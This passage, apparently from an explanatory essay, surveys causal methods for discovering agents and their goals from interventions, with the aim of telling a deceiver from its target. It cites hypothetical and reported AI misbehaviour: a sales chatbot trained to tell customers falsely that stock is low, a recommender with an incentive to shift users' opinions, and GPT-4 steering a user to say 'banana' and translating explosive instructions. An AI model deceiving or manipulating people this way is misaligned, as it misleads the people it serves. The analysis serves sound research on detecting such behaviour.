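The search on each pair stops as soon as it finds a difference, so it can find an existing arrow after only a few comparisons. In the mouse's graph, however, 23 of the 30 pairs have no arrow, and each of those needs the full set of comparisons.

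Kenton's estimate would hold for the whole procedure if one setting per pair were enough. For the mouse, a sensible guess such as *p* = 0.75 reveals that the cheese affects the rule. A guess made without knowing the system is riskier. Deterministic ice can make the mouse always land where it was heading, on the opposite side, on the left or on the right. The last two kinds completely hide its response to the cheese. The risk is much greater in some other systems. If an alarm goes off only when all ten of its sensors are on, the effect of any one sensor shows up in just one of the 512 settings of the other nine.

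The table also understates how much testing is needed, because mechanisms have more than two values. Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can give each variable any deterministic rule for how it depends on its parents. A yes-or-no variable with *m* yes-or-no parents has 2^(2^*m*) such rules, which is 4 for one parent, 256 for three and more than four billion for five.

Interventions also differ in how much work they take. Forcing the mouse's heading takes one episode, but changing the ice or the cheese means letting the mouse learn again. The ice and the cheese each have four deterministic settings, so testing every combination takes 16 rounds of learning, or 160 with ten repetitions to average out luck. That is easy with a simulated mouse but would be impractical for a system that takes weeks to train.

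Noise is also a problem, because the algorithm compares exact probabilities, whereas an experimenter has only samples and must decide when a difference is large enough to count. Suppose that each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference where there is none, and that these errors are independent. A pair with no arrow then has a 1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56% chance of producing a false one in 16 comparisons. The mouse example has 23 such pairs, so this would add about 13 false arrows to the seven real ones. A practical version would need to correct for the number of tests, which the published algorithm does not do.

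### Ways to make discovery cheaper

Kenton and colleagues note in a footnote that leave-one-out discovery may not be the most efficient method. The object-level graph has no cycles, so a standard algorithm for acyclic graphs could handle that part, and a more efficient algorithm for cyclic graphs could handle the mechanisms. They add that faster algorithms usually require stronger assumptions.

In the mouse example, 18 of the 30 pairs need no test if the experimenter assumes that object-level variables never affect mechanisms and that each mechanism controls only its own variable. The order of events removes three more, because the mouse chooses a heading before it lands and lands before it eats. Six of the nine remaining pairs are between mechanisms, and to test each of these the experimenter now holds only one other variable fixed, the third mechanism, instead of four. The drawback is that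 the check in step 3 no longer does anything, so the procedure would not detect an error in how the modeller divided the variables.

Another approach is to choose more informative experiments. *CORE* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks interventions and builds a causal graph from the results. It worked on graphs of up to 10 variables that were not in its training data. A mechanised graph with only five object-level variables has 10 variables in total.

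Kenton suggested on the forum that the system could be described with fewer variables if testing took too much work. He expected that this would seldom change whether the method finds any agency, but he had no results to support this, and he warned that it could change the number of agents. Using fewer variables is therefore risky when trying to tell a deceiver from a target.

### Has anyone run it on a learned system?

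No one appears to have published a run of the whole procedure on a learned system. Kenton and colleagues work through their own examples by reasoning about how an optimal agent would respond to each intervention. They say their algorithms could make automatic discovery possible, mainly where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. MacDermott and colleagues later called the algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice".

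Everitt was not troubled by this in the forum discussion. He thought the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts such as influence, incentives and agency, and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". Carey also saw some gain in clarity, but thought the definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

Everitt's defence is reasonable for a system whose workings we already know, because a thought experiment can settle how to draw its graph. The paper uses the method this way. A thought experiment is less help when we can't predict a system's responses, which is the usual situation when someone suspects deception. There isn't even a small demonstration of the method, although one would need only those 160 rounds of learning by the mouse on a three-square board. It would at least show how often ties, slow learning and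 noise make the two terminal tests give wrong results.

MacDermott and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on a laptop, using their predictive measure of goal-directedness. They tested policies for a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The measure requires running various policies in the environment, but it takes far less computation than retraining the system under test. The score also depends on which situations the system happens to encounter. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in the 2022 method might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its usual behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

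### A related test in reinforcement learning

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) address a related question in *Discovering What You Can Control*. They run interventional tests on reinforcement-learning systems to find which parts of an agent's observations its actions can affect, a method they call interventional boundary discovery. A simulated robot might receive six numbers that describe its own body, mixed with 50 or 100 "distractors" that its actions never affect. Some distractors fluctuate just as the real measurements do, and others drift as the episode progresses, so they look relevant to anyone who observes without intervening.

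The method collects two batches of 80 runs, with 200 steps per run. A simple hand-written policy moves the robot in one batch, and every action is random in the other. The method measures how much each observed number typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, then compares the two batches with a statistical test. It corrects for the number of tests so that no more than about 5% of the numbers it selects should be false positives. This gives a list of the observations that the actions affect. The procedure takes 32,000 simulation steps and two to three minutes on one processor core.

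Liu and colleagues tried this in 12 settings based on six standard control tasks. On average, 95% of the observations that the method selected were ones that actions could reach, and it found 95% of those that they could. They then trained agents on the selected observations and compared their scores with those of agents that saw everything and of "oracle" agents that saw only the true measurements. These are average scores over five training runs, with 50 distractors:

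| Task | All observations | Selected by intervention | True measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Running | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 365 | 587 | 775 |
| Walking | 902 | 792 | 785 |
| Hopping | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the method matches the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings. The match in the hopping task is weak evidence for the method, since neither agent learned to hop. In the walking task, the agent that saw everything did best, so the distractors did no harm there. The most striking result is in the arm task, where choosing observations by their statistical association with the actions gave a score of only 12, no better than keeping them all.

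To isolate the reason, Liu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which a hidden process influenced both the robot's actions and 12 of the distractors, so the two were correlated although neither caused the other. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of true measurements found, and is 1 for a perfect list. Selection by association fell from 0.92 without the hidden process to 0.40 with it. The interventional method's score did not fall (0.93 without, 0.95 with), because the hidden process does not influence random actions.

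Liu and colleagues use the same logic as leave-one-out discovery, but they vary only the actions and hold nothing else fixed. Two batches are then enough to test every observation, however many there are, but the method can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. In the mouse example, it would show that the heading affects both the position and the cheese, but not that the heading affects the cheese only through the position.

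The test also can't show who the agent is. Liu and colleagues know from the start which signals are the actions, and they run the test before training any agent. Half of the runs come from random numbers and half from a fixed formula. The same test on player T, who decides whether to attack, would show what an attack affects, but would give the same answer if T were a tripwire. Finding the agent requires testing the opposite direction, whether changes in the world change the rule behind the actions.

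The two methods could still work together. Under the assumptions of Kenton and colleagues, a decision rule can have terminal edges only from variables that the decision affects. A quick test with random actions could therefore shorten the list of candidates before the resource-intensive rounds of learning begin. For the arm with 50 distractors, it would reduce 56 candidates to about six.

The search for goals would leave out any variable that this first test missed. If the system were a deceiver, that variable might be the one that tracks the target's belief. In the hopping task, the method found only 75% of the true measurements. Liu and colleagues also built six observations for the arm. The actions affected the average level of these observations but not their step-to-step changes, and the standard version of the method found none of them. It found all six when they added a test of the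 averages.

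## From responses to decisions, utilities and separate agents

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It takes the graph that Algorithm 1 has labelled and turns it into a game graph, the diagram of a causal game with one colour for each agent. Kenton and colleagues build it from three rules:

- A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism.
- A variable is a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism.
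- Two variables belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, either directly or through a chain of other mechanisms.

All other variables are chance variables. The algorithm then drops the mechanisms and keeps the arrows between object-level variables. The mouse example has one terminal edge, *Ũ* → *D̃*, so the mouse's heading is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and both get the same colour. The mouse's position is a chance variable, because the edge from the ice to the mouse's rule is not terminal.

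### How the colouring draws the agent boundary

In the job market from Hammond and colleagues, the third rule treats the worker and the firm's hiring system as separate agents. Each does better by adapting to the other, so arrows run both ways between their decision rules. Neither arrow is terminal, because the worker would gain nothing by adapting to how the system hires if being hired affected nobody's payoff, and the system would gain nothing by adapting to who gets a degree if it could not observe degrees.

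The firm's payoffs also matter to the worker, since they determine whom the firm wants to hire. But leave-one-out discovery holds the hiring rule fixed while it changes the firm's payoffs, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these payoffs are irrelevant once the worker knows the hiring rule. The only terminal edges therefore run from the worker's payoff to the worker's rule and from the firm's payoff to the hiring rule. These edges form two separate groups, so there are two agents.

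Algorithm 2 separates agents by their goals rather than their bodies. If someone chooses lunch for its taste and a route to work for its speed, and neither choice affects the other's result, the algorithm reports two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because no experiment could show whether completely independent decisions came from one agent or two. The algorithm makes the opposite error when two agents share a utility variable, as the human and the robot do in an "assistance game", and merges them into one.

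Mistakes in the earlier tests can also make the colouring wrong. A single false terminal edge from the firm's payoff to the worker's rule would merge the worker and the firm into one agent, so neither could count as deceiving the other. If the experimenter missed the worker's only terminal edge, the worker would not appear in the game as an agent.

### One agent with two decisions, and a chain with none

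In 2021 Langlois and Everitt described the modified-action Markov decision process, a model of a machine whose actions a human can override. At each step *t* the machine sees the current state and makes a decision *D_t*. The action actually taken, *X_t*, is a separate variable, and the decision affects later states only through it.

Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips and proposes a short or a long route for each. A short trip earns 10 and a long one 6, but the operator blocks a proposed short route with probability *r*, and a blocked trip earns nothing. Proposing the short route therefore earns 10(1 − *r*) on average. When *r* = 0.2, this is 8, so the robot proposes the short route. When *r* = 0.5, it is 5, so a robot that knows about the change proposes the long one. The mechanism for the operator's override therefore has an arrow into the robot's rule, *X̃*₁ → *D̃*₁, even though the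 robot never sees whether the operator will block a particular trip. The arrow is not terminal, because the response would disappear if the route taken had no effect on earnings.

The robot values total earnings, *U*, for their own sake. Terminal edges run from *Ũ* to both *D̃*₁ and *D̃*₂, so Kenton and colleagues identify one agent with two decisions. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the policy as an ordinary node with an arrow from the override into it, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. Placing the policy among the mechanisms shows that the agent knows how overrides work but decides based only on the state.

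If the modeller recorded each trip's earnings separately, as *U*₁ and *U*₂, the result would then depend on whether the first trip affects the second trip's earnings. If it does, for example by draining the battery, *D*₁ has a terminal edge from each utility, and the robot is still one agent. If the trips don't affect each other, the method identifies two agents in the robot.

At the other extreme, Kenton and colleagues consider a chain *X* → *Y* → *Z* that contains no agent. For example, rain might raise a river that turns a waterwheel. If an experimenter makes the wheel stiffer in every run, the river will still rise with the rain exactly as before. There are no arrows between mechanisms, so Algorithm 2 finds no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph. The mouse's object-level graph, *D* → *X* → *U*, is also a chain of three variables, so only the arrows between mechanisms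 distinguish the two systems.

### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the true game graph if the real system satisfies five assumptions:

1. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each group that these lines connect must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
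2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent plays a best response in every situation in which it might have to decide.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules and always picks the first.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function, or set it to any constant if it has no parents.

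The first assumption ensures that the colours are correct, and Kenton and colleagues think it is the assumption most likely to exclude interesting cases. It rules out shared utilities and agents whose utility is not downstream of their own decision. It even rules out the mouse that likes the right-hand square for its warmth, because this mouse's position is a utility and its heading can affect the cheese only through its position.

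The method may still work for that mouse, depending on how much the mouse likes the warmth. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and the warmth, which is on the right, is worth 0.5. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, the right is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the left 0.9, so the mouse heads left. Its decision rule responds to where the cheese is likely to be, and the algorithms correctly find one agent with two utilities. If the warmth is worth 2, the mouse tries to reach the right-hand square wherever the cheese is, and the algorithms classify the cheese as a chance variable. The assumption excludes both mice, although the method fails only for the second.

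The second assumption requires that agents learn about every intervention, try to maximise their utilities, and make good use of whatever they observe. Real systems often accept less than the maximum. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that stop changing their policy once no change would gain them more than some small amount. A mouse that ignores differences of less than 0.5 might not react when the experimenter moves the cheese on the original ice, where the two directions differ by only 0.4. The experimenter could still detect its response by removing the ice and making the cheese's location certain, which raises the difference to 1.

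Requiring a best response in *every* situation also removes some unwanted arrows. Workers in the job market know whether they are hard-working or lazy, so the proportion of lazy workers doesn't affect what a lazy worker should do, given the hiring rule. But if there are no lazy workers, a policy can include any instruction for them and still be a best response overall, so the proportion affects which policies are acceptable. Hammond and colleagues find an arrow from the proportion to the worker's policy if they require only a best response overall, and none if they require a best response in every situation.

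The third assumption rules out switches made without a motive, such as those of the bandit algorithm that always starts with arm A. Under the fifth, the experimenter has enough control to reveal any response.

The fourth assumption is a weak version of the principle of independent mechanisms. It allows the mechanism of a non-decision to respond to another mechanism, as a click model does when engineers refit it, provided that the edge isn't terminal. But it also assumes part of the conclusion. A relay might start in a random position, stay there while a lamp is lit, and flip when the lamp goes out. If someone rewires the lamp, the relay ends up in whichever position now lights it. This response stops if the relay no longer affects the lamp, so the relay passes both terminal tests. Anyone who thinks that a relay decides nothing will reject the fourth assumption, and the proof gives them no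 reason to accept it. The theorem shows that the algorithms find whatever adapts in this way, but the claim that such adaptation makes something an agent depends on the philosophical argument.

### Why the recovered graph is correct

The proof, which Kenton and colleagues call Theorem 1, checks the arrows, the decisions, the utilities and the colours in turn.

Leave-one-out discovery finds the arrows of the causal graph by definition, but a game graph also has arrows that show what an agent can see when it decides. Suppose the mouse can see a coin toss that has nothing to do with the cheese. Its own rule ignores the coin, so watching the mouse would not reveal the arrow. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can impose the rule "go right on heads", which reveals the arrow because the mouse's heading then depends on the coin.

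Now take any real decision *D*. The first assumption guarantees that a path runs from *D* to one of the agent's utilities, *U*, without passing through another. The proof uses this path to build an experiment in which only one thing is at stake:

1. Make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that *U* = 1 if *D* = 1 and *U* = 0 if *D* = 0. Make everything else ignore *D*.
2. The agent chooses *D* = 1, by the second assumption.
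3. Reverse the function for *U*, so that *U* = 1 only if *D* = 0. The agent now chooses *D* = 0. *U*'s effects on its own children play no part in this, so the response passes the first terminal test.
4. Cut *D* off from its children and reverse *U* again. Every rule now has the same expected utility, so by the third assumption the agent doesn't switch. The edge *Ũ* → *D̃* keeps its terminal label.

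For the mouse, this means removing the ice and moving the cheese from certainly right to certainly left. The path must avoid the agent's other utilities because, if a strong liking for warmth lay on it, reversing the cheese would not be enough to turn the mouse around. The same argument works for every real utility, because the first assumption connects each one to some decision. The fourth assumption directly rules out any other variable becoming a decision.

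No other variable can become a utility. Suppose that *W* is not a utility and the experimenter cuts it off from its children. With all the other mechanisms fixed, a change to *W*'s mechanism can affect only *W*, which no agent values. No agent's expected utility changes, so no agent has a reason to change its rule, and by the third assumption none does. The same reasoning applies when *W* is a utility that only another agent values, so a terminal edge never crosses from one agent to another. The terminal edges therefore divide the variables into the groups that the first assumption describes, with one colour for each agent.

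### Finding decisions under weaker conditions

An experimenter who wants only to find the decisions can get by with less. According to Kenton and colleagues, Algorithm 2 will identify a decision if:

- the model includes a utility that the decision affects, or a variable on the way to one;
- that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour;
- the experimenter has interventions that change which policy is best;
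- the agent can respond to those interventions.

A model of the mouse that omits the cheese still meets these conditions. The mouse's rule responds to the ice, and because the position now has no children in the graph, it has no outgoing links that could be cut to stop the response. The heading is still a decision, but the position is now labelled as the utility.

These conditions allow false positives. Suppose a mouse values only cheese, but when both directions are equally good it chooses the one more likely to land it on the right. This breaks the third assumption. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse still changes its heading with the ice, so the edge from the ice counts as terminal and the mouse's position counts as a second utility. One could argue that this mouse has a faint preference for the right, and that the method has correctly detected it. A false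 positive caused by noise in the experiments is harder to defend.

In the abstract of the journal version, Kenton and colleagues claim to discover "the presence of agents" rather than agents. This wording fits the weaker conditions, which can show that something in a system is making decisions without showing how many agents there are or which goals belong to which agent. An analysis of deception needs the full result because it has to distinguish the deceiver from the target.

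### Strategic relevance and Algorithm 3

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph. A modeller who has drawn a game by hand can use it to predict which mechanisms will respond to which, then test those predictions by experiment.

It uses a test that Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, devised to break large games into smaller ones that are easier to solve. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the second decision's rule can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. In one of their examples, Alice considers poisoning a tree that blocks the view from her planned patio. The tree belongs to her neighbour Bob, who can't tell whether she has poisoned it but can see whether it is sick, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice's decision relies on Bob's rule, because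 a doctor might save the tree. Bob's decision does not rely on Alice's rule, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chances of survival are the same whether or not she poisoned it.

Koller and Milch's graphical test for this is called s-reachability. To find out whether the rule for *D′* matters to decision *D*:

1. Add a new parent to *D′*, representing possible changes to its rule.
2. Treat *D*, and everything the agent sees when it makes that decision, as known.
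3. Check for an open path from the new parent to one of the agent's utilities downstream of *D*.

A path is open if information can pass along all of it. A known variable blocks the path if one of the path's arrows leads out of it. If two of the path's arrows point into a variable, that variable blocks the path unless it, or something downstream of it, is known. For Bob, the path runs from the new parent through the poisoning and the tree's sickness to its death. He can see the sickness, so the path is blocked.

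An agent's rule can still be relevant to another agent that sees its action. In another example from Koller and Milch, one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's rule to work out what the bet reveals about the card. In the graph, arrows from the new parent and the card meet at the bet. Because the second player sees the bet, the path from the new parent through the card to the second player's payoff is open. Player T is in the same position, because T sees whether S defends but not whether S is weak.

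If the test finds no open path, the rule is irrelevant in every game with that graph. But if it finds one, Koller and Milch prove only that the rule matters in at least one such game, because particular numbers can cancel its effect. An experimenter who can impose any deterministic mechanism can avoid those numbers, so Kenton and colleagues can prove that, under their five assumptions, Algorithm 1 draws an arrow into a decision rule exactly when the test finds an open path.

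Koller and Milch applied the test only to decision rules. Algorithm 3 uses the extended version, which covers every mechanism, including those for the ice and the cheese. It gives each variable a mechanism, then adds an arrow *Ṽ* → *D̃* whenever *V* passes the test for decision *D*. The arrow is terminal if *V* is one of the agent's own utilities and *D* can affect *V* along a path that doesn't go through another of them. Kenton and colleagues' pseudocode omits the condition that *V* must be one of the agent's utilities, although their explanation and proofs include it. Followed literally, the code would label the mouse's position a goal, because a path runs from its heading to its position.

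All this takes very little computation. A game with ten variables, three of them decisions, has 27 pairs to check, and each check only involves tracing paths through the graph. Discovering the same arrows by experiment could take about 100 million comparisons. However, tracing paths only works if the game graph is already known and correct.

### When the two translations are inverses

If a game graph satisfies the five assumptions, translating it into a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and back with Algorithm 2 returns the original (Kenton and colleagues, Theorem 2). This can fail when the first assumption does not hold, as with the mouse that likes warmth. Algorithm 3 gives a terminal edge to the mouse's position but not to the cheese, which the mouse can reach only through its position. Algorithm 2 then returns a game in which the cheese is a chance variable.

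Theorem 3 covers the round trip that starts from a mechanised graph, and it needs more conditions. The graph must come from a game that satisfies the five assumptions, and every mechanism with an incoming arrow must also have an incoming terminal edge. The fourth assumption then implies that only decision rules respond to other mechanisms. Without this condition, the round trip loses information, because a game graph cannot record a response in the mechanism of a chance or utility variable.

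Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the lost information affects a judgement about safety. Earlier work proposed having a content recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. In the game graph, the user's later opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the design looks safe. But if engineers fit the model to past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which changes what the recommender learns to show. The mechanised graph contains this route from users' reactions to the recommender's policy, but Algorithm 2 drops it and Algorithm 3 cannot restore it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysing incentives from the game graph alone is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

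## Trained model or training process: which system adapts

Suppose engineers retrain a content recommender every night on the day's clicks. If users' tastes change on Monday morning, the recommender still follows its old rule on Monday afternoon but has a new one by Tuesday. An experimenter who tests it on Monday afternoon finds no causal arrow from tastes to its rule and concludes that it makes no decisions. If the experimenter waits a day, the arrow appears, and the recommender counts as an agent. The conclusion depends on how long the system has to adapt, and therefore on whether the experimenter treats the overnight training as part of the system.

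Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 20°C will still switch the heater on when the room is at 18°C, and will leave it on as the room gets colder. The finished thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would probably have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is too warm. The thermostat together with its creation process (the design, training or selection that produced it) is therefore an agent.

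Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Most trained policies would pursue something different only if someone retrained them in a different environment. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and no longer responds to changes in what its actions lead to. They conclude that the training process is an agent and that the policy it produces generally isn't.

### Why count the creation process?

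Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Detecting goal-directed behaviour will therefore often require including that process in the analysis, which they admit may seem inconvenient.

The case for including training is strong when the behaviour in question is deception. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot by rewarding it for each sale, and the chatbot learns to tell customers, falsely, that stocks are running low. The company then freezes the chatbot. If customers stopped caring about stock levels, it would still make the claim, so on its own it fails the adaptation test, and a formal analysis of it would contain no deceiver. But the chatbot makes the claim because doing so increased sales during training. If customers had not cared about stock levels then, it would have learned to say something else. An experimenter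 who includes the training can find this dependence and identify sales as the goal.

The rock in the pipe is still not an agent when we include the process that created it. Nobody chose the rock for its size, so the same rock would have been there if the pipe had been wider. A plug that a plumber cut to fit the pipe is different, because the plumber would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe.

### What the wider boundary costs

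If the system includes the manufacturer as well as the product, almost anything that people make on purpose passes the adaptation test. Flint's bottle cap does not count as an optimising system on its own, but its manufacturer would have made wider caps for wider bottles, so the cap and the manufacturer together pass. This result is uninformative because the manufacturer was already an agent.

For deception, it matters which part of the combined system adapted. The tripwire described earlier, which responds only to retreats, could not be a target. But the person who laid it might have set it differently if they had learned that weak players had become common. If the experimenter counts that person as part of the system, the game has a target again. Any false belief about player S's strength would be the person's, and the wire would only carry out the person's decision.

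The wider boundary also makes the experiments much harder. If the system under test includes its training, each round of learning becomes a complete training run, and even the mouse needed 160 rounds. Nobody can rerun the design process for a thermostat that is already installed, so the experimenter has to judge what the designers would have done.

Another drawback is that the combined system may have a goal that the finished part lacks. A notation for what a system would do under each possible change helps show how this happens.

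### Policy oracles

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, follow Kenton and colleagues in treating agents as systems that adapt, and represent such a system as a policy oracle. For a causal model *M*, this is a map

Γ: I_M → Π_M

from the set of interventions on the model to the set of policies. For each change that someone might make to the environment, Γ gives the policy that the system would then follow. A policy oracle is robustly optimal if Γ(*I*) maximises expected utility for every intervention *I*.

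The mouse on the ice has two policy oracles, one if it can still learn and one if it can't. Each cell shows the direction the mouse takes and its chance of getting the cheese.

| Chance of landing where it was heading | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Mouse that relearns | Frozen mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 |
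| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left, 0.70 | Right, 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right, 0.70 | Right, 0.70 |

The relearning mouse does as well as possible in all four cases. The frozen mouse is a constant policy oracle, which assigns the same policy to every intervention. Choosing between the trained model and the training process therefore means choosing which map from interventions to policies to write down. The two maps agree in the original environment and in the last row, where the two changes cancel out. An experimenter who tried only that intervention could not tell whether the mouse adapts.

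Real systems usually fall between these extremes, responding to some interventions and not to others. Robust optimality is a very demanding condition because it covers every intervention, including ones the system cannot detect.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Ward and colleagues use policy oracles to infer what a system intends from its behaviour. Roughly, an outcome counts as intended if the system changes its policy once the outcome is certain to happen anyway. They apply this test to experiments that other researchers published in 2022 using CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

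By default, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right end, and it ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, went to the coin wherever it was. When the coin was directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

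They add that the full definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which is infeasible in practice. The result for the agent that ran to the end shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the agent's choice of policy.

A system may also care about an outcome and still not react to the guarantee. If someone feeds the mouse on both sides of the ice, it has no reason to prefer either side. A mouse that kept going right out of habit would seem never to have wanted the cheese. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, but only for robustly optimal agents that depart from an alternative policy only when they gain by it. A mouse acting out of habit fails the second condition. In CoinRun, habit is a weak reason to think that the agent that ran to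 the end still wanted the coin, because it also ignored coins that it would have had to go and fetch.

The other agent's success is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks, because that agent can see the coin. Like the mouse that smelled the cheese before moving, it may be following one fixed rule, "go to the coin", with a different input each time.

The two training runs differ in where the coin appears throughout training, which is a change to a mechanism, and they produced different policies. The training process therefore responds to the coin's location. If the experimenter counts the training process as part of the system, that system is an agent that pursues coins, even when the finished player runs past them. Anyone who attributed the training process's goal to the player would predict the player's behaviour wrongly.

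The sales chatbot could go wrong in the same way. Training selected its false claim that stocks are low because the claim increased sales, but the finished chatbot might repeat it to a customer who has already paid. In that case, the training process pursued sales, and the chatbot only acquired a habit of making the claim.

### Language models have fixed weights but respond to what they read

The weights of a language model normally stay fixed while people use it, like those of a frozen policy, but a user can tell it in plain words that the situation has changed, just as an experimenter can tell a person. Ward and colleagues argue on this basis that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was approximately a robustly optimal policy oracle. It adapted to information in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning, fairly robustly across tasks such as programming, mathematics and translation.

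Whether this counts as adaptation depends on how we define the model's rule. On a strict reading, the rule is the fixed function from all the text the model receives to its reply. Nothing anyone tells the model can change this function, so a language model in use never adapts. But this reading may exclude people too. News of a price change is also an input, and we could describe a shopper's brain as a fixed function from everything the shopper has ever perceived to what the shopper does next.

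A more useful approach separates what stays the same over many conversations from what varies between them. Suppose a company gives the model a standing instruction that describes its refund policy, and customers then write to the model. This approach treats the instruction as part of the set-up and each customer's message as an observation within a run. The decision rule is the function from customers' messages to replies, given the instruction. If the company changes its refund policy and updates the instruction, and the model then answers the same messages differently, the rule has responded to a change in a mechanism.

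On this reading, a language model can adapt to any change that it can read about in its text or infer from the conversation. If the company changes its refund policy without updating the instruction, and no customer mentions it, the model will behave as before. Its policy oracle is constant over changes that can't be detected from the text. The model would need retraining to adapt to those changes, and the system that adapts would again be the model together with its trainer.

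An experimenter therefore has to make sure that the model receives information about an intervention. Providing it in words creates another problem, because the text can affect the reply in other ways.

### GPT-4 and the guaranteed outcomes

Ward and colleagues faced this difficulty when they tested GPT-4. They gave it a scenario and recorded its reply, then added a few words to the scenario that made some outcome certain. If the new reply differed in meaning, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the outcome.

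| Scenario | Original reply | Added information | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is already on its way | Yes, chew an aspirin unless allergic |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana", and the user asks about breakfast | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agrees and stops hinting |
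| The same | The same | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting at a yellow fruit |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | Translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

The first three rows are as expected. GPT-4 seems to have intended the user to get medical help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In a further test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. Ward and colleagues count "monkey" as an intended step towards the goal.

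In the last row, the test, if applied naively, implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the French text was about C-4 until the user named it, in which case teaching the user was unintentional. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. They allow that teaching the user may then have been intentional.

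The added sentence guarantees that the user has the knowledge, but it also includes the word "C-4". As a control, an experimenter could name the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused this request, the guarantee would not be needed to explain the refusal. Any test that intervenes through words needs controls like this, including a test for whether a model is trying to mislead someone.

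Ward and colleagues caution that it can be hard to tell whether a reply has changed meaningfully, that replies can depend on subtle features of the prompt, and that it is unclear how far terms such as "agent" and "policy" apply to language models. Their definition can attribute an intention to anything that adapts, and they think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also print only one exchange for each condition, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 would have answered differently by chance. The dialogues are best read as early demonstrations of a method, since they are poor evidence about GPT-4's typical behaviour and no evidence about the models that have replaced it.

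### What past behaviour leaves undetermined

All these tests require someone to intervene, which is much harder than watching a system at work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that watching is often not enough to infer what a system would do if its environment changed, even when the system is an ideal agent. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model of the world, that it maximises expected utility within this model, and that the model is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

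Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. During training, 40% of patients have a good outcome with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. It then starts seeing patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training data exactly but disagree about these new patients:

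| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| With the second drug, on model A | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| With the second drug, on model B | 80% | 40% | 0 |

An observer who has seen only the training environment can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict what it will prescribe.

The observer can still calculate the size of the uncertainty. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the fixed level. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so this group could raise or lower the advantage by as much as 0.6. The AI may therefore believe the advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

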